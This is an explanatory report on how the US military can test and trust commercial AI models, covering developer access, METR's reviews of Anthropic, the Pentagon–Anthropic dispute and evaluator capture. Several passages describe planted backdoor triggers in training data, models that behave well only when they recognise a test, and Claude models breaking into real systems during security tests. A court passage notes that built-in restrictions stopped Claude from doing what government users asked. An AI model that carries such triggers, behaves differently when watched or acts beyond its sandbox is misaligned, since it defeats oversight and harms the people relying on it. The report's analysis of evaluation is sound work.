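The vendor of a vehicle detector can hand over the software, and the government can then run it as often as it likes on footage withheld from the vendor. A large language model is usually run by the developer or a cloud provider, and the customer sends it questions and receives answers. A tester can measure how good the answers are, but the developer has most of the evidence about why the model gives them and whether it will keep doing so.

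### What the developer holds

Companies guard the model weights most closely, and with good reason, because anyone who copied them would have the product. Without the weights, a tester can still measure how often a model misreads an intelligence report. But the tester can't run the model without the company's cooperation, keep a fixed copy for comparison, or look inside it for the cause of an error. The tester also can't be sure that the model hasn't changed since the day before.

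A developer's training records show what the model learned from, including any published test questions. A tester without those records can write new questions and see whether the model's score falls, which would suggest that it had memorised the published ones. The tester will find it harder to tell whether training taught the model to do well on that style of test without improving its real work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same difficulty with published tests of whether models behave as their developers intend.

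Training data can also contain text that an enemy planted to make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. If the phrase occurs in one request in a million, 10,000 random test questions have about a 1% chance of including it, but the enemy can use it at any time. Training records might reveal the planted text to someone who knew what to look for.

Developers also have unpublished test results. An outsider can repeat the published tests but can't learn how many others the company ran or how they came out. A company that ran twenty tests and published the best five would give a true but flattering picture. Other unpublished facts concern the safeguards around the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor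 chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider could not have discovered this by sending questions to the ordinary product.

Records of failures are especially useful to a tester, but the developer has to find them first, and its search can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. The scan missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth case in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case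 as serious.

Finally, developers know what they are about to change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased model called Model 2 as well as models already in use. A military tester who asks a model the same questions every day can detect a change only after it has happened. Under the Pentagon's 30-day deployment target, an intelligence unit may finish testing a model just before its replacement arrives.

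### Three levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator can only send queries. In June, METR (2026) mostly worked this way when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to its abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, although it occasionally misread detailed instructions. METR could not establish a limit from these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. Its overall judgment also drew on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

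Military testers more often need a lower limit on performance, such as evidence that a model summarises at least 99 in 100 reports correctly, and queries are better suited to this. As with the drone detector, 299 independent successes without a failure would give 95% confidence, provided that the test reports resemble real ones and the model does not change. But if the company runs the model on its own computers, it may be able to see the test questions.

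At the next level, evaluators also see internal documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted draft, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed reviewers five passages that it withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions. Testers can use such documents to decide where to look, which may save thousands of queries, but the documents cover only what the company has investigated.

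If a model's full weights were on a government network, testers could use secret material without the developer seeing it. They could also keep a fixed copy of the model, retrain it on military data, and use the weights to calculate which small changes to a question are most likely to produce a wrong answer. They would need expensive computers and scarce specialists, and even then they might not be able to explain a particular error.

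The table compares what a tester could learn at each level.

| Tester's question | Queries only | Queries and internal documents | Weights on a government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model make mistakes on our work? | Measurable | Measurable, with hints about where to look | Measurable, on secret material the developer can't see |
| Did training include the test questions? | Indirect signs | Often, if the records are complete | Indirect signs |
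| Has the model failed elsewhere? | Only from public reports | Yes, where the company has found and recorded it | Only from public reports |
| Does a hidden phrase change its behaviour? | Only if a tester happens to use it | Possible clues in training records | A more thorough search, with no guarantee |
| Will it stay the same? | Not knowable in advance | As far as the company discloses its plans | Yes, for the government's copy |

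The Pentagon would learn most from having both a model's weights and its developer's records. With only the weights, it could examine the model thoroughly and still not know that a fault it found had appeared in a hospital six months earlier.

### What METR saw, and what it could not see

METR's work with Anthropic illustrates what privileged access adds, although it concerns catastrophic risks and not military usefulness. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using the company's internal version of the report.

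The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and training. Buyers cannot keep relying on those limits as models improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The clearest benefit of access in the review came from examples missing from the public report. They led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

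The reviewers still relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not search the company's records for failures it had overlooked. They described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the review. But when a company has that right, the public cannot know how many critical reviews it has blocked.

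Some uncertainty affects developers as much as outsiders. Anthropic lists, among other limitations, that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead both the company and its reviewers, and more documents would not necessarily solve that problem.

Anthropic gave METR, a third-party evaluator, wider access in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article in Japanese, reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. They also got company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

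METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of two assessments based on extensive access that appeared on 5 November, considered the danger of AI taking over AI research. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and expected the public version to change as a result. Outside reviewers can therefore improve a developer's case as well as check it.

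METR could not publish all the evidence it was given access to. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer who saw it might have reached a different view.

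A Pentagon tester who relied on the published assessment would have to take much of it on trust. Government reviewers could ask to see the evidence, but Anthropic would probably want assurance that rival suppliers would not get that evidence through the Pentagon. Access also varies between suppliers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside AI companies, but xAI, which also supplies the Pentagon, did not.

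### The July 2025 awards

The Pentagon began buying from these developers on a large scale before it had explained how it would check their models. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for agentic workflows, each worth up to $200 million. The department would pay for work as it ordered it, so it could spend less than the $800 million total.

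For DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a reporter asked the Defense Department what it had done to establish that the models could be trusted in military work. A defense official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks as part of its prototyping and was using "risk management practices" throughout, but would not say more. The official mentioned future assessments but no completed test. That is a reason for concern, though the department may have tested the models and not wanted to discuss it.

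Shanahan, who led Maven and then the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official had missed an easy chance to say that the department would work with the companies on testing. He said that confidence in a model had to come from both the companies' own results and the government's ability to run tests itself. He also wanted to know whether the government had received the weights, which he said would be "a big deal" because it could then do much more than with access to the model alone.

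Anthropic told DefenseScoop that "we do not share our model weights." OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. Anthropic's official pointed to the company's safety testing, its scores on public leaderboards and an international certificate for managing AI responsibly. These provide some evidence of the company's care and the model's general behaviour, but they don't measure how well Claude does a particular military job.

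Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called independent assessment a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She said such assessments usually took much longer than the contracts had allowed. Based on published results, she expected the four models to fall short of the usual defense standards for critical uses. She accepted that some experimental contracts might not need this scrutiny, but the Pentagon had said these contracts would address critical national security problems.

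Khlaaf's example was xAI's model Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler after the company changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. The incident shows that a developer can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Testers with a fixed copy of the weights would still need to control the system prompt.

Her argument for independence is strong, but her prediction about defense standards is less certain because general scores, high or low, are weak evidence of military performance. A small trial on low-risk work can provide better evidence, though staff may come to depend on the model before anyone has judged the trial. Shanahan believed that some people in the Pentagon were already using such models without permission.

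### Who decides what a model is fit for?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who should decide how the military may use Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them, and the company refused.

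Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly at the time that the most advanced models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. He later said that the company's exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Anthropic argues that it has seen how its model fails and should not have to supply it for work it considers unsafe. Makers of conventional equipment set operating limits for similar reasons.

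The Pentagon replied that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes, and that a vendor restricting a critical capability would be inserting itself into the chain of command. Besides being responsible for the mission, commanders know what the alternatives are. An imperfect system may sometimes be less dangerous than none, and an AI company is poorly placed to judge when that is true.

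Tests could have helped to settle part of this disagreement. Anthropic knew how Claude failed in general, but it needed the military's sensors, targets and conditions to learn how often Claude would misidentify a target in a particular weapon. The Pentagon could provide these, but without the model's weights it could not be sure that a good result would hold for the next version. A joint test would have given both sides better evidence, but it would not have settled how much risk to civilians and troops is acceptable or whether the government should use AI for mass surveillance, which are questions of law and values.

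Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department's stated reasons concerned control of the model, not poor results. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cited Anthropic's refusal, its power to change the model's guardrails and weights, and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that the questions had raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

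Many outsiders thought the label was a misuse of the law. A group that included former CIA director Michael Hayden and retired military leaders wrote that the law was meant to protect the country from foreign adversaries, and called its use against an American company "a category error".

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside a designation under section 3252 of Title 10, which defines the risk as coming from an adversary. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions made no difference. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the court noted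 that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The majority also replied to the point about the kill switch, saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is the strongest part of the department's case, because a version that the military has tested and frozen will soon be out of date, and a new one may behave differently. But OpenAI, Google and xAI can retrain their models too, so changing suppliers does not remove the problem. The department would need to be able to test each new version, whoever made it.

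Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling could also make testing harder, because a developer that fears exclusion has less reason to volunteer that its model is unfit for a job.

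On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

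### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon had come to depend on Claude before trying to remove it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI system able to operate in the department's classified cloud until shortly before the dispute. It was also part of Maven Smart System, a Palantir-run platform that the military was using in its Iran campaign. Running a model on a classified network doesn't necessarily give the government its weights, so the department's testers could have Claude on their own secure systems and still only be able to query it.

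Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. It sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later had to amend the agreement. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Testing could mean anything from comparing a few answers to a full operational test with typical users, and the deadline for removing Claude favoured the quickest option.

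Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials in September expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and described early use of "military-tuned" models. Tuning may make a model more useful to the military, but like any retraining, it makes the developer's earlier tests weaker evidence about the model.

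The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of BBC reporting. It had planned to stop by the end of August, but removing Claude took longer because it was built into several systems. A department that has this much trouble leaving a supplier is in a weak position to demand that supplier's test records.

Staff who use commercial models through GenAI.mil, the department's website for generative AI, also see only the answers. But their everyday use could give the Pentagon a large record of how the models fail at military work, which developers do not have. To build this record, the department would have to collect the errors and share them with its testers.

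## Do evaluators shade their findings toward those they depend on?

Everyone who evaluates military AI depends on somebody with a stake in the result. Testing firms need more contracts, research centers need sponsors to renew their agreements, and government testers need developers to supply models and data. An evaluator under this pressure can get a weak system through without outright lying, by choosing slightly easier test footage or calling a serious fault minor.

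Capture happens when overseers come to serve the interests, or adopt the outlook, of those they oversee. A testing firm may go easy on a program office that it hopes will hire it again. A government tester who wants to work for a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it. Evaluators who rely on a developer's records may miss whatever the developer overlooked or chose not to share. People who work together for years may come to see problems the same way, even if none of them gains by it.

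### The theory and its limits

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler was writing about industries that use government power to help themselves. In military testing, the government is also the customer, and the office that most wants a good result is often part of the government.

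Later work made the theory less sweeping. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities, and covers models in which companies influence regulators through jobs, selective information and coercion. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that observers often diagnose capture on thin evidence. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the commission regulating railroads would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it only shows what one interested party expected. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree.

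Capture does not require dishonesty. Zingales (2014) writes in *Preventing Economists' Capture* that capture is so common because ordinary economic incentives drive it, and that it would be easier to fight if it were illegal.

A shared outlook is the hardest cause to prove. According to ProMarket, the legal scholar James Kwak thinks regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as friends, as members of their own group, or as having higher status. That could easily happen in AI, where a government tester may have studied with a developer's engineers and regard the leading companies as the top of the profession. But in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that showing such ties changed a decision is hard, because regulators always have several reasons for what they do.

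The most useful evidence comes from fields where researchers could compare evaluators' findings with an independent measurement, or see what happened when the source of the evaluators' pay changed.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly audits by private firms. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

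The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the independent readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

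| System | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one. This is strong evidence that the old system, and not just the auditors' character, caused the false reports. The factories then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

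Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the individual changes because they introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

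The Pentagon could copy much of this design. A central office could assign testing firms to programs, pay them, and rerun a fifth of their test cases. If a firm shaded ten results and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of them was. The office would need to keep a copy of the tested model, since a developer that updates its model monthly might replace it before the recheck.

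The size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over. Factories in Gujarat paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for audits that often cost more than that to do properly, and many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the readings. There is no public evidence of such crude fabrication in military AI testing. Rechecks also work better on questions with a right answer, such as whether a truck is in the frame, than on judgments about whether software is useful in combat.

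Another difference is that there are few buyers and testers. Random assignment changes little if only two firms have the skill and security clearances for a job. A common pool would protect a firm from one program manager, but the firm would still depend on the Pentagon, whose leaders may want the system too. Because the results are secret, a firm that reports honestly can't easily use its record to win customers elsewhere.

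### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers (the issuers) in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds.

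For bonds issued from 1971, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, according to the 2011 summary by Jiang and colleagues, and it occurred only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. A general change in the bond market is unlikely to explain the result, because S&P's ratings were measured against Moody's.

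The increase alone does not prove bias. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. Its explanation is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has a contract with. An agency can learn more from a client and also give it the benefit of the doubt, so both effects could have contributed.

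This disagreement matters for military AI because developers hold so much of the evidence. A tester who is close to a developer may write a more favourable report because of that relationship, or because internal records resolved the tester's doubts. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that access can also make an evaluator more critical. The two explanations for a favourable report are hard to tell apart without outcomes to check it against. Bonds provide such outcomes because borrowers publicly repay or default, but the military may wait years for a war and then keep secret how well its software worked.

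The problem can also arise when the government pays for the test. A program office that has promised a system may prefer a flattering test, just as an investor who already owns a bond may prefer a flattering rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings were biased according to their client's position. Scrutiny from more sophisticated investors reduced the bias. The independent test office could scrutinize military testers in a similar way if it has enough specialists.

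The bond effect was small, but small effects matter near a pass mark. If a contract requires a detector to find 90% of vehicles and its true rate is 88%, a tester can turn a fail into a pass by leaving out just a few difficult clips.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's inquiry (2020) is relevant to AI because the government had left part of the evaluation to the manufacturer. Good Morning America explained that Congress requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to run a program that delegates some certification work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees therefore worked on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them.

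The committee found several cases in which these employees failed to tell the FAA about possible safety problems. In some of these cases, an employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA, and the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes, according to Business Jet Traveler.

Boeing also had test data that the FAA lacked. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond when MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, activated unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. The test pilot called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to share this result, and the committee thought it should have been.

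More expertise inside the FAA might not have been enough. FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) notes that the report came from the committee's Democratic majority. The report examines one disaster and doesn't compare delegated certification with the alternative. It also lists faulty engineering assumptions among the causes, and an independent evaluator might have shared those assumptions.

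Still, the Pentagon similarly relies on what AI developers choose to disclose, and military secrecy probably makes the problem worse. Investigators studied the MAX crashes in public, and two similar crashes within five months made the fault hard to ignore. But when a vehicle detector misses a truck, the unit using it may never know the truck was there.

### The Army's own tests of the Bradley

Government testers face pressure too, even when no company is involved. In the 1980s the Army was buying the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, a lightly armoured carrier meant to take soldiers into battle alongside tanks. POGO's *The Army's Lousy Tracked Record* recounts how the Bradley's aluminium armour led to a long conflict between the Army and Jim Burton, an Air Force officer who tested weapons for the Pentagon. Burton wanted the Army to fire real weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition.

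The Army had already run a first phase of live-fire tests. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) found that the Army had set test conditions that made the vehicle seem less vulnerable. The official who monitored the tests said the Army avoided a catastrophic loss by aiming shots away from critical areas. GAO's second *Bradley Vehicle* report (1986) describes how the Army began a second phase in March but suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department.

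Much of the dispute was about where to aim. The Army proposed choosing points within an ellipse around the vehicle's apparent centre, because gunners learn to aim there. It said the ellipse would contain 68% of the hits expected from such shots. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) explains that the true figure was 39%, apparently because of a statistical error. If aiming errors follow a bell curve, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation in a single direction, such as left to right. A shot can also miss high or low, and the share that falls within a one-standard-deviation ellipse is only:

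1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 39%

The figure was even lower in combat records, where only 29% of hits from the RPG-7, a common Soviet anti-tank weapon, fell within the Army's ellipse. The difference mattered because of a controversy over moving less vulnerable components toward the vehicle's centre, where most of the test shots would land.

GAO found no evidence that the Army meant to bias the choice of shots, but thought the method was likely to bias it anyway. That makes the Bradley a better warning for AI testing than outright fraud would be. The Army's procedure used combat data, training doctrine and statistics, and each step sounded reasonable. Testing an AI on drone footage with the vehicle near the middle of the frame could sound just as reasonable, since operators try to keep targets there.

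GAO argued that random selection is the only way to avoid even the appearance of bias, but that it wastes expensive shots and makes no use of what experts know about weak points. As an interim solution, GAO suggested choosing some shots at random and letting experts choose the others. For the drone software, testers might draw 200 clips at random and let analysts pick another 100 that they expect to be difficult. Only the random clips would give a fair estimate of how often the software fails in the conditions sampled, but the analysts' choices might expose faults that random clips would miss.

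GAO also reported that realistic tests threatened officials whose careers depended on getting a system through the purchasing process. It did not question anyone's integrity, but concluded that the incentives seemed to favour goals that competed with soldiers' needs. The testers also depended on the military services for vehicles and aircraft to shoot at. Nobody had made the services responsible for supplying these targets, so test officials spent much of their time promoting the program and competing for them. AI testers who have to ask a program office for data and models are in a similar position.

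Congress responded by requiring realistic live-fire tests of the Bradley and of new systems. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) says Burton's tests saved American lives by forcing the Army to improve the vehicle's armour and fire protection. It was answering a writer named Donnelly, who thought Burton had been wrong to insist on such stringent tests and that the 1991 Gulf War had discredited the reformers. POGO has long taken a position on weapons testing, but GAO's findings support its main point that the Army's early tests gave too favourable a picture.

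Today's service test agencies don't answer to program managers, but they still belong to the service that wants the system. An Army tester who reports that a new drone doesn't work may disappoint the generals who decide the tester's next post.

### Do evaluators favour future employers?

Testers may also think about their next job outside government. Chicago Booth has surveyed research on this "revolving door" in other fields, and the results conflict.

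Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann examined more than a million US patent applications from 2001 to 2015. Examiners who later left for industry granted more patents than their colleagues, and 10–16% more to the companies that eventually hired them. In a separate study, credit analysts gave their future employers ratings about a fifth of a notch too high.

By contrast, a study of more than 35,000 careers found that bank regulators who moved to the private sector had tended to be tougher before they left. Lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private firms had also won tougher settlements than their colleagues, although they may have chosen the easiest cases. Private employers may prefer to hire people who are good at their jobs.

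Elisabeth Kempf's work on credit analysts helps reconcile these findings. Analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers overall, but less accurate about the banks that hired them. A person can build a reputation for general rigour and still be lenient toward one company. Kempf warned that she had few examples of analysts rating their future employers.

Military AI testers have less chance to build a public reputation, because outsiders rarely see their reports. The developer they are testing often does see their work, and there are only a few leading developers to work for. These conditions probably make favouritism more likely than in banking, but nobody has measured it. There also seems to be no public count of how many people move between the Pentagon's test offices and AI companies.

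### Detachment 201

The most visible movement is in the other direction, from companies into the military. In June 2025 the Army launched Detachment 201, a reserve unit for senior technology executives who advise the Army part-time (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). The Army made four executives from Palantir, OpenAI and Meta lieutenant colonels. They kept their company jobs, so their conflicts of interest are current, unlike those of an official who hopes to be hired later.

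The rules were unclear at first. Army officials said the executives would not take part in contract decisions. But Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the executives had received commissions without a clear promise to stay out of future defense business, and that there was almost no systematic oversight of the conflict of interest.

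A year later the Army described much stricter rules. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), members must withdraw from any matter that affects their financial interests. They file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task. The law also bars them from choosing vendors. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said Palantir's Shyam Sankar could not work on AI programs as a reservist but had helped manage talent.

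These rules deal fairly well with direct financial conflicts, but they are harder to apply to general advice. Suppose an executive from an AI developer tells generals that language models are ready to help plan operations. The advice could help the whole industry, including the executive's company, even though the executive has not recommended a product or chosen a vendor. Advice on what the Army needs can also shape a contract long before officials compare bids. Because the disclosures are confidential, outsiders can't check how strictly the lawyers treat such cases.

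The Army says the first group influenced work on autonomous systems, defences against drones, and munitions supplies, but it has given few details. Its public descriptions don't suggest that members tested an AI system or decided whether one was ready. The unit is therefore evidence that companies have access to senior officers, but not evidence that anyone has shaded an evaluation.

That access is growing. In June 2026 the Army commissioned executives from Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, along with a co-founder of Facebook's AI research arm. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reported that concern is growing because members' companies hold billions of dollars in defense contracts. The Navy plans a similar program, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

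Executives also move into senior civilian posts. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Michael Obadal, in line to become the Army's second-ranking civilian, worked for the defense company Anduril. Unlike a part-time adviser, an official in that post can affect budgets and priorities across the service.

### The case for letting people move

AI specialists learned much of what they know by building models that the government has never had. Reserve service brings in some of that knowledge without people having to give up their private careers and salaries. Miller told DefenseScoop that members had worked inside Army units and helped place software developers in them. He also argued that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform who shares their conditions.

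Jane Pinelis worked at research centers before running AI testing inside the Pentagon, and her move shows how directly such experience can help evaluation. Strict limits on later employment could discourage people like her from joining the government. Kempf made this point about financial regulators, and Wollmann, who generally favours slowing the revolving door, agreed that a government relying only on its own staff would have few experts to draw on.

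The risk depends heavily on the job. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could teach Army testers how language models fail, or help them build tools to find those failures, without learning how any company's model had scored. Letting the same engineer choose the test questions for OpenAI's next model would be much riskier, however honest the engineer was.

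## Who can waive testing, and who answers when a system fails?

An evaluator can report that the drone software finds 88 of every 100 vehicles, but someone else has to decide whether that is good enough for combat. The decision depends on what the unit would otherwise use, what harm could follow from missing a truck, and how long the mission can wait. If the two jobs stay separate, nobody has to report 88% as 90% to get a useful system into the field, because an official can openly accept the lower figure and take responsibility for the risk. Some officials can also waive the testing that produces this figure.

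### Who decides

In an ordinary program, the testers only advise. A senior acquisition official decides whether to produce the system, and a commander then decides whether to use it in a particular operation.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires additional approval for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then, tests must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and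 shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

A working group advises these officials, and every member must be a government employee or an active-duty service member. Contractors can't join the group but can supply evidence, so members need enough skill to question what contractors tell them.

This senior review does not apply to weapons that only engage targets a person has selected, or to supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, Breaking Defense reported. Either no program had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did.

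The Pentagon is also consolidating its drone work. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and its planners were due to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress by the end of December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has. Like the military services, a command that both buys drones and promotes their use would need an outside check on its tests.

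### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War that treats some testing as an obstacle. He ordered the department to eliminate "blockers", including those in test and evaluation, certification, security approvals for software, contracting and hiring. The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute or refer other obstacles to more senior officials. Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

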